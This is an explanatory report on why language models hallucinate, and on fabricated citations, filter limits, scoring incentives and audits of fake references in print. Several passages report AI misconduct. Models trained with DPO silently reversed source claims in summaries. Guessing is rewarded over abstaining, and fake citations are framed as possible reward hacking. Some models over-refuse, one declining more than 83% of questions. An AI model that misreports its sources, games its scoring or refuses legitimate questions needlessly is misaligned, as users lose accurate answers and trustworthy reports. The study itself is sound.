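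A model could answer the question about cleaning products with "Bleach and vinegar are generally safe together in a well-ventilated room, but always read the label and consult a professional if unsure." This sounds careful but is dangerously wrong. Deleting the advice at the end would make the answer sound more confident, but the claim about bleach would be just as false.

Yuan and colleagues print the reasoning for the two fireworks answers from OpenAI's models, and neither passage shows the model checking a fact. GPT-5's reasoning for its cautious answer is about what the policy allows and includes a decision to "stress training". o3's reasoning for its confident answer puts the chance of a misfire at "maybe 1 in 10,000 etc.", with no calculation.

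Readers also cannot rely on hedges to show where a model has altered its source. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise short reports, each in two versions that made opposite claims. A summary counted as faithful if it repeated the report's claim, even a false one, with or without a clearly separate note of disagreement. After training on example answers, the open model Tulu 3 70B summarised 90.9% of the reports on safety-related topics faithfully and reversed the claim without saying so in 6.2%. After preference training (DPO), those shares were 36.3% and 46.9%. The share in which it softened the claim, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "alleges", rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

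The reports were artificial and written to sound authoritative. In a test on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared, and the most common fault was a softened claim. The caution in such a summary comes from the model, not the post. A lawyer who relied on one could tell a court that an opponent "suggested" something the opponent had stated outright.

### Effects on accuracy

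Few experiments isolate the effect of safety training on accuracy. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues came close by training versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the safety examples. After DPO, the version without them was 7.5 percentage points more faithful when summarising safety-related reports, but slightly less faithful on factual and mathematical topics. It also averaged lower on general ability tests, at 59.1 compared with 64.3 for the version trained with the safety examples, so this experiment shows no sign that safety training makes a model less capable.

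A model that changes a document's false health claim into a true one has misreported the document, even though the new claim is correct. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can make a model less faithful to its sources on sensitive subjects, but not that the training removes factual knowledge from the model.

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same lead author, tested 26 models on questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It scored each answer by how close it came to the national average, with 1 as an exact match. Over three successive stages of training, the open model OLMo 32B's refusal rate on the most sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7%. Its accuracy on those it answered rose from 0.599 to 0.670, then stayed almost level at 0.667.

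These figures alone cannot show that the model's knowledge was intact, because the later stages of training taught it more than safety and the questions it still answered may have been the easier ones. The researchers therefore also examined the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers when refusing. Across the models, these probabilities matched the surveys slightly better than the answers the models gave openly (0.718 against 0.690). This suggests that refusal training often stops a model from giving an answer it could have given, without making the answers it does give more accurate.

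Training for accuracy can weaken refusals. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that changes that made a small Llama model more truthful also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

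## Why passing a filter is not evidence of accuracy

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. A filter that screens for harm passes harmless truths and harmless falsehoods at about the same rate. Learning that a text has passed should therefore leave a reader about as confident in its accuracy as before.

### The argument

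For citations, the argument runs as follows:

1. A content filter scores a text for listed kinds of harm, such as hate or violence.
2. A real citation and an invented one can be alike in everything that affects those scores.
3. Whether the cited work exists depends on the world outside the text, for example on whether a university ever accepted a thesis with that title.
4. A reader therefore cannot tell from a pass which of the two citations is real.

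In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from the same university in 2002. A harm classifier would score both titles close to zero because they list ordinary topics in computer science. Finding out which thesis exists requires the university's records or a copy of them.

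The real title may have appeared in a guard model's earlier training data, but training the model to classify harm would not lead it to give the invented title a higher score.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 harmless citations, of which 2,000 are false, and a filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, whether real or false. It blocks 8 real citations and 2 false ones. Of the 9,990 that remain, 1,998 are false, which is 20%, the same share as before. In this case, passing the filter gives a reader no added reason to trust a citation.

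### Three objections

The argument above applies only to filters that score harm. Others, such as Microsoft's optional groundedness detector, check for false statements. Passing such a check is some evidence of accuracy, but only for the statements it checked and only to the extent that the check was sound.

A company could also train a classifier to recognise misinformation as one more category of harm. The classifier would learn what typical misinformation looks like and could catch well-known false claims. It would do much worse with a sentence such as "The polls close at 8 p.m.", which can be true in one town and false in another. The wording is the same in both cases, so no classifier can separate them without information about which town the writer means and when its polls close.

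Some falsehoods are harmful, so a filter that removes harmful text also removes some false text, but the effect is small. If 1,000 of 10,000 statements are false and the filter blocks 60, of which 50 are hateful lies and 10 are true, the share of false statements falls from 10% to 9.6%. If all 60 had been accurate instructions for committing crimes, the share would have risen to 10.1%. Citations to ordinary scholarly work contain hardly any hateful lies, so filtering them doesn't provide even this small benefit.

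The third objection is that developers train the models themselves to abstain, or say "I don't know," when they lack the knowledge to answer. If models did this reliably, getting an answer at all would be good evidence that it was right.

In March 2025, Anthropic published research that traced the calculations inside one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Iain's blog article *Why AI models hallucinate*, the research found a circuit, meaning a group of linked calculations, that is active by default and pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question names someone familiar, a "known entity" signal suppresses this circuit and the model answers.

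The signal can go wrong because a model may recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contrasts Michael Jordan with Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Jordan's name switches off the refusal, and the model has plenty of facts about him. Karpathy's name may also be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even when the model lacks the detail the user wants. Anthropic's researchers tested this explanation by altering the circuit directly. They could make the model invent facts about fictional people, and could stop it from doing so by strengthening the refusal.

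A request for papers by a prominent scholar contains this kind of name. The experiment covered one small model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it shows how such an error can arise but not how often it does. Iain also describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026, in which models struggled most with obscure facts that had left some trace in their training data. They were more likely to decline questions about completely invented things, which fits Anthropic's explanation.

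Abstention still makes a measurable difference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, as a share of answers given |
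|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

An answer from GPT-5-mini was twice as likely to be right as one from o4-mini, because GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions. The objection is right to the extent that an answer from a model that often abstains deserves more trust. But the questions were chosen to be hard, and more than half of GPT-5-mini's answers were still wrong. Adding an instruction to guess if unsure also eliminated nearly all of its abstentions. A request for exactly five citations might have a similar effect, although this experiment did not test that. None of this evidence comes from the content filter, which would have passed the answers in all three rows.

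### Why models state falsehoods

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text, and the resulting model is called a base model. All later training, including refusal training, is post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training then fails to remove them.

Their proof links writing a valid statement to the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model gives every possible text a probability, so anyone can use it to take this test. A statement counts as valid if the model's probability for it is above a cutoff, and as an error if it is not. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then sets a minimum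 for how often the model will produce errors when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know". The misclassification rate and δ below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | Share of the test statements that the model sorts wrongly | 10% |
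| Valid statements ÷ possible errors | Acceptable answers to a question, divided by plausible wrong ones | 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.5% |
| δ (delta) | Gap between the model's output and the training text in how much lies above the cutoff | 1% |
| Error rate | Share of the model's own statements that are false | At least 18.5% |

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that valid statements making up 20% of the training text fall below the cutoff. The model misclassifies these statements, but they make up only 10% of the test because valid statements fill half of it. This is why the formula doubles the misclassification rate. A model whose output matches its training text will also put about 20% of its output below the cutoff. Valid statements can account for very little of that 20%, since there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so almost all of it must be errors. The two subtracted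 terms allow for the small valid part and for any mismatch between the model and its training text. False statements that the model rates above the cutoff add at least twice as much to its error rate as to its misclassification rate, so they cannot bring the error rate below the formula's minimum.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If there were a gap, the model could predict its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training favors changes that improve prediction. A small δ is a weak form of confidence calibration, and the better calibrated a base model is in this sense, the more firmly the minimum applies.

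The misclassification rate is low for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that a model can learn from other examples. It is high for birthdays, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help anyone predict the next person's. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its research, compares predicting birthdays to sorting pet photos by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could do reliably, however advanced.

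For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues estimate the minimum error rate from how many facts appear only once in the training text. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of obituaries appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays in the next batch will not be in the sample. A base model trained on that sample should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Hardly any national capital appears only once, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

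The 20% figure is a good approximation only with a lot of data, because the full formula also subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With 100 million examples, a once-only share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%, before subtracting δ. With one million, the guaranteed minimum drops to less than 8%.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced the link between once-only facts and errors, in a simpler setting without questions or abstention. Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the link in experiments, which Kalai and colleagues say largely support it. The mathematics does not test whether a statement is true. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the original framework treats a statement as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents the training text came from.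 By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The later papers let the researcher decide what counts as an error, so the proof also applies when errors are defined as false statements, as long as the training text contains none.

Invented references need a different explanation, because few references should be once-only facts. A published work usually appears in many places, such as the author's web page, library catalogues and other papers' reference lists, yet chat models became notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores a list of titles much less reliably than a database does. They give letter counting as another error caused by the form of the model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".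 It processes text in chunks of several letters, so the spelling is not directly available to it. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

If the explanation is right, better models should invent fewer references, even though they still can't predict an unrecorded birthday. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026, in Russian) reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references.

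Real training text also contains mistakes, which a model can repeat. Post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### What the scoring rewards

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors remain after post-training because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model is 10% confident in an answer, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses gains about 100 points and produces about 900 false answers, none of which lowers its score.

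The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The test sets a confidence target, t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a misprint that the *Nature* version corrects.) A model with confidence p then scores p − 3(1−p) on average if it answers. This is zero when p is 0.75, so answering pays only above that level. The same calculation works for any target:

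| Confidence in the answer | Plain accuracy, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every column, so a model should answer wherever the number is positive, which under plain accuracy is always. The right target depends on the use. Someone trying to remember what an acronym stands for may be happy with a guess, but a lawyer might want t = 0.99, where one invented case loses as many points as 99 correct ones gain.

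Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader and a ten-point scale. It gives 3 or 4 points to an answer that does not help the user, but a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so WildBench may also favour guessing. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful still scores better on these tests by guessing.

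They also ran an experiment to show how judging models by accuracy alone can discourage developers from fixing the problem. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then tried a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also discarded some correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When scoring included a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

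Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be, so good results on such a test may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

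The experiment shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of the guessing in real products comes from developers trying to raise these scores. OpenAI writes in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers can also resist the incentive. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though, by default, it gets fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini.

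### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their argument uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. They number all possible models of a certain kind, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. This produces a consistent set of correct answers that every model on the list gets wrong at least once. A slightly more elaborate version makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data.

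The proof is sound, but the mathematicians chose its "correct answers" so that the models would get them wrong. It doesn't establish that models must also fail on real questions about case law or medicine. Xu and colleagues list some realistic problems, mostly in logic and mathematics, that are too hard for models to compute in the time available, but looking up a citation is not among them.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. But they claim that any model that answers some questions beyond its training examples will be wrong under some possible set of correct answers. This does not establish whether the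 model will be wrong in the actual world.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, arguing that an infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. If a model failed only on questions longer than a million pages, it would fail on infinitely many, and no user would ever notice. They prove that with enough good training data, and some knowledge of how long the questions are likely to be, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired. The result gives little indication of how much data would be enough in practice.

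"Inevitable" is therefore too strong for a model that may abstain. But abstaining can make a model less useful. Iain reports that in HalluLens, a 2025 test that also counts needless refusals, one small Llama model declined more than 83% of the time, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. A model that declines this often is of little use for research, and its developer will be under pressure to make it answer more. A model that can abstain may also fail to do so when it should, so a submitter cannot assume a citation is correct just because the model could have declined to give it.

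The theorem by Xu and colleagues does not cover models that can consult outside sources, such as a database. They also mention "guardrails", programmed rules that constrain a model's output, as a possible remedy. Such a rule could help if it made the program look something up. A harm filter does not look anything up, so their remark does not support treating a pass as a sign of accuracy.

### What post-training does to confidence

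A model can abstain when it should only if its confidence is well calibrated, as it often is in base models. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often each option was correct. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, post-training in which a model practises and receives rewards. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames this on penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

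The *Nature* paper also says that well-trained models "should be poorly calibrated", in the theorem's narrow sense that their output should not match their training text. A base model that lacks information about a person's birthday may spread its guesses evenly over the year, which accurately reflects its uncertainty but produces a wrong date almost every time. A model that answers "I don't know" instead departs from the training text, so δ rises while its errors fall. Users need what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, where a model asked to answer only above a certain confidence does so.

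The four models in the February 2026 experiment abstained more often when the instructions set a higher confidence target, but not often enough. At targets of 75% and 90%, each would have scored better by declining every question. So when told to answer only if more than 75% confident, each model got fewer than three quarters of its answers right. All four models have since had successors, and the questions were hard, so the result does not measure how overconfident current models are on everyday tasks.

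Post-training can also improve calibration if developers reward it. Iain describes a December 2025 study in which a model with 4 billion parameters, trained to match its confidence to its accuracy, did as well as or better than much larger models at judging its own uncertainty. OpenAI's summary suggests size may matter little because a small model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Extra reasoning has mixed effects. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned before answering, while some other models became more confident.

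A well-calibrated model can still give wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 90% confidence to each of its citations will get one in ten wrong on average. If the errors are independent, about 41% of its five-citation lists will contain at least one false citation.

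## How often models get facts wrong, and how many errors reach print

Measured error rates for recent models range from near zero to over 90%, and much of the difference comes from what researchers count. Some tests count wrong answers to factual questions, while others count references to works that do not exist or claims that the cited source does not support. Researchers also divide by different totals. A model that declines half the questions has a lower error rate if they divide its errors by all the questions than if they divide by only the ones it answered.

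### Recalling facts

AA-Omniscience tests how much a model knows and whether it abstains when it lacks the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page of the company that runs the test, gives three main figures for each model:

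| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly |
| Net score | Correct answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false. For example, a model with an accuracy of 66.2% did not answer 33.8% of the questions correctly. If its hallucination rate is 58.6%, it gave wrong answers to 58.6% of that 33.8%, which is 19.8% of all questions, or about one in five.

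Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The table below adds a hypothetical small model to show how misleading the rate can be. The last column ignores partly correct answers.

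| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 66.2% | 58.6% | 20% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Invented small model | 10% | 8% | 7% | 42% |

The small model has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but its answers are the least reliable. The last column shows how likely an answer is to be wrong once the model has given one.

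Scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as correct ones. The rise to 67 understates the improvement, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorised test questions probably do not explain the rise, because the average net score across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions. The test questions are hard, so people asking everyday questions should see fewer errors.

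### Claims that the source does not support

The HalluHard test looks at longer answers that cite sources. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, it starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model then asks two follow-up questions, which turns each test into a short conversation. The researchers check separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim attached to it. These are the error rates for the research questions:

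| | Faulty references | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search cut Opus 4.5's reference errors by about four fifths, but its content errors by only about two thirds. With search on, unsupported content was about four times as common as faulty references for Opus 4.5 and eight times as common for GPT-5.2. A likely reason is that search returns real works, but the model can still misreport what they contain. A submitter who checks only that each source exists would therefore miss most of these errors.

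Search works much better for short questions with a single answer. GPT-5 Thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which o4-mini got about a fifth right without help. About 3% of the answers in the test's key are probably wrong, so there is little room for a higher score.

Errors in HalluHard also became more common as a conversation went on, except in programming. The model receives its own earlier answers as part of the conversation and builds on their mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. Asking follow-up questions in the same chat is therefore a poor way to check a reference.

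Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both have successors, which probably make fewer errors. Within the GPT-5 family, the average error rate without search fell from 85.1% for the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews, and they searched for each work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a citation, though some other models still do.

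Queen and Zou repeated the citation test, along with tests of 49 other widely cited findings, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class 22 of the 50 findings, including this one, as "expired", meaning that the trend across newer models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the label alone does not mean that fake citations have disappeared. In a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the leading models' rate of fake citations is at or near zero. Queen and Zou class the finding on false statements about niche subjects as weakened, not expired.

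In another study from autumn 2026, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues found far more fabrication. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models without web search to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four scholarly indexes. By this measure, 55.4% of all responses were fabricated, as were 35.3% of those from the five models released in 2026.

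Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. At the other extreme, the small model Ministral 3B fabricated references in 98.4% of its responses.

The two studies tested different models and set different tasks. The newest model Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, four months before the newest one Queen and Zou tested. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to cite, and may choose famous ones, whereas a model filling a gap in a finished passage needs a reference for one particular statement. The wording of the request may also matter. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that, in open models with up to 72 billion parameters, asking for citations sharply increased fabrication after post-training.

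Together, the results suggest that a leading model rarely invents works when it surveys a subject, but is less reliable when asked to find a reference for a sentence someone has already written.

References to real papers can also contain false details. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title belonged to a real paper and at least one identifying number led to that paper. They then checked the journal, year and authors.

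| | Verifiable | Authors correct, among verifiable references | Correct in every detail, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, but Sonnet usually got the authors wrong. The typical error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, which a quick search for the title would not catch. The study did not test whether the papers supported the passages, so even a reference with every detail correct could be the wrong one to cite.

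Users of free products may see less of the improvement. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the newer GPT-5.1 did worse than the early GPT-4o models, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. The researchers conclude that free and low-cost models are probably not improving at legal citations. Their evidence supports this up to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. Newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

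### From one reference to a whole list

Even when few references are fake, a long list has a much higher chance of containing one than a single reference has of being fake. If 1% of references are fake, the chance that all 30 references in a list are real is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The list therefore has about a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. If 0.1% of references are fake, that chance is about 3%.

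| Fake references | List of 5 | List of 10 | List of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57%, the GPT-5.1 rate for legal citations | 29% | 49% | 87% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |

At the GPT-5.1 rate, about half of all legal drafts with ten citations would contain a false one. Even if only 0.1% of citations were fake, about 3,000 of 100,000 unchecked lists of 30 citations would contain at least one fake.

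The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice they often cluster, because a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get several references wrong. Topaz and colleagues mention a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. When errors cluster, fewer reference lists contain a fake than the calculation suggests, but those lists contain more of them.

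### Counts in published work

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers looked up the titles in two large catalogues of scholarly work and matched 95.1%. They then set aside non-academic sources, corrected titles the software had misread, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

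A small share of the cited titles still had no match. Some of these were real works missing from the catalogues, a problem that also existed before ChatGPT. The researchers therefore used the share of unmatched titles from before language models spread as a baseline, and attributed the later excess to hallucination. This method estimates how common fake references are across the whole literature, but it cannot identify individual ones.

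| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The first three collections hold preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across all four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to December. The true number is probably higher, because their method detects only titles that do not exist. It misses real papers cited for claims they do not make, which Zhao and colleagues believe is the more common error.

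Rates were higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the view that language models caused much of the rise. The fake references also tend to be scattered across papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who recognises most of a reference list may have little reason to suspect the rest.

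Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. arXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, although invented references are 4.5 times as common in the papers they reject as in those they accept. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references pass moderation. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

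Topaz also led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers that cite at least one nonexistent work:

| Year of publication | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
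| 2026, first seven weeks | 1 in 277 |

The share rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026 but is still much lower than Zhao and colleagues' figures imply. In their PubMed Central sample, the share of papers with a few unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about one paper in 70. The gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz's team tried to separate fabrications from formatting errors one by one, so it may have left out doubtful cases that a statistical excess includes. Both audits show a steep rise beginning around mid-2024, and that increase is more certain than the share itself.

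AI research papers also contain false references. *HalluCitation Matters*, a January 2026 study cited by Zhao and colleagues, reports 300 papers with hallucinated references at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members work on language technology. Another analysis found incorrect references in 1.1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Some of these references listed authors named "John Smith" and "Jane Doe".

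The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that citation errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation. This argument is reasonable for an experiment whose results do not depend on the reference, but weaker for a literature review or a legal argument, where the sources are the evidence. Liu and colleagues and other trackers have identified more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations.

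### Why totals can rise while rates fall

The number of invented references in print depends on how often models invent them and how many references people take from models without checking. Suppose authors publish 100,000 unchecked references from models in one year and 20% are fake. Then 20,000 fakes reach print. If the rate later falls to 5% but authors publish 800,000 unchecked references, the number of fakes doubles to 40,000.

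AI use has grown. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. That figure includes authors who used a model only to correct their English, so it is weak evidence of how many asked a model for references. Many authors use free or older models instead of the ones that do best in tests.

Publication delay adds to the effect, because a paper published today may contain references that a model produced a year or more ago. Turner's example is an article on student assessment that came out in April 2026 and relied on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The papers that Topaz's team counted in early 2026 would mostly date from 2025 or before, so their rising numbers are compatible with Queen and Zou's finding about the models of late 2026. Because most papers written with those models have yet to appear, the counts cannot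 show whether better models will reverse the trend.

Fake references already in print can also spread without a model, because authors often copy references from earlier papers. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has entries for a growing number of works that do not exist, because other papers cite them. Someone who searches for such a title will find a result and may conclude that the work is real.

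## Tools that check facts, and what they can guarantee

A guarantee includes a promise, the assumptions it depends on, and how often it holds. "Our tool reduces hallucinations" leaves out the assumptions and the frequency. "Every work cited in this answer is in our index, provided our code works as designed" includes all three. A good test result is not a guarantee, because a tool that does well on one set of documents may do worse on another.

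Fact-checking tools differ in what their makers can promise:

| Tool | Promise | Assumption | How often it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation matching | Every cited record came from the tool's index | The code is correct | Always |
| Grounding detector | A score for how well a supplied document supports the answer | The document is accurate | No stated rate |
| Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks | The claims follow from a set of formal rules | Language models translated the rules and the claims correctly | Always, if the translation is right |
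| Conformal factuality | No false claim remains in the answer | New questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold | At a chosen rate, such as 80% of answers, on average |

### Matching citations to retrieved records

Some research tools prevent invented references by never letting the model write a reference itself. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes one way to do this:

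1. The system searches an index of publications and labels the results R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model drafts an answer from these results and puts a label after each statement.
3. Ordinary code compares every label with the list of results. If a label is not on the list, the model has to write the answer again.
4. Code replaces each label with the reference details and a link from the index.

The third step does not use a language model, so the same draft always gets the same result. A correct comparison blocks every unknown label, even when the model does not follow an instruction to cite only real works.

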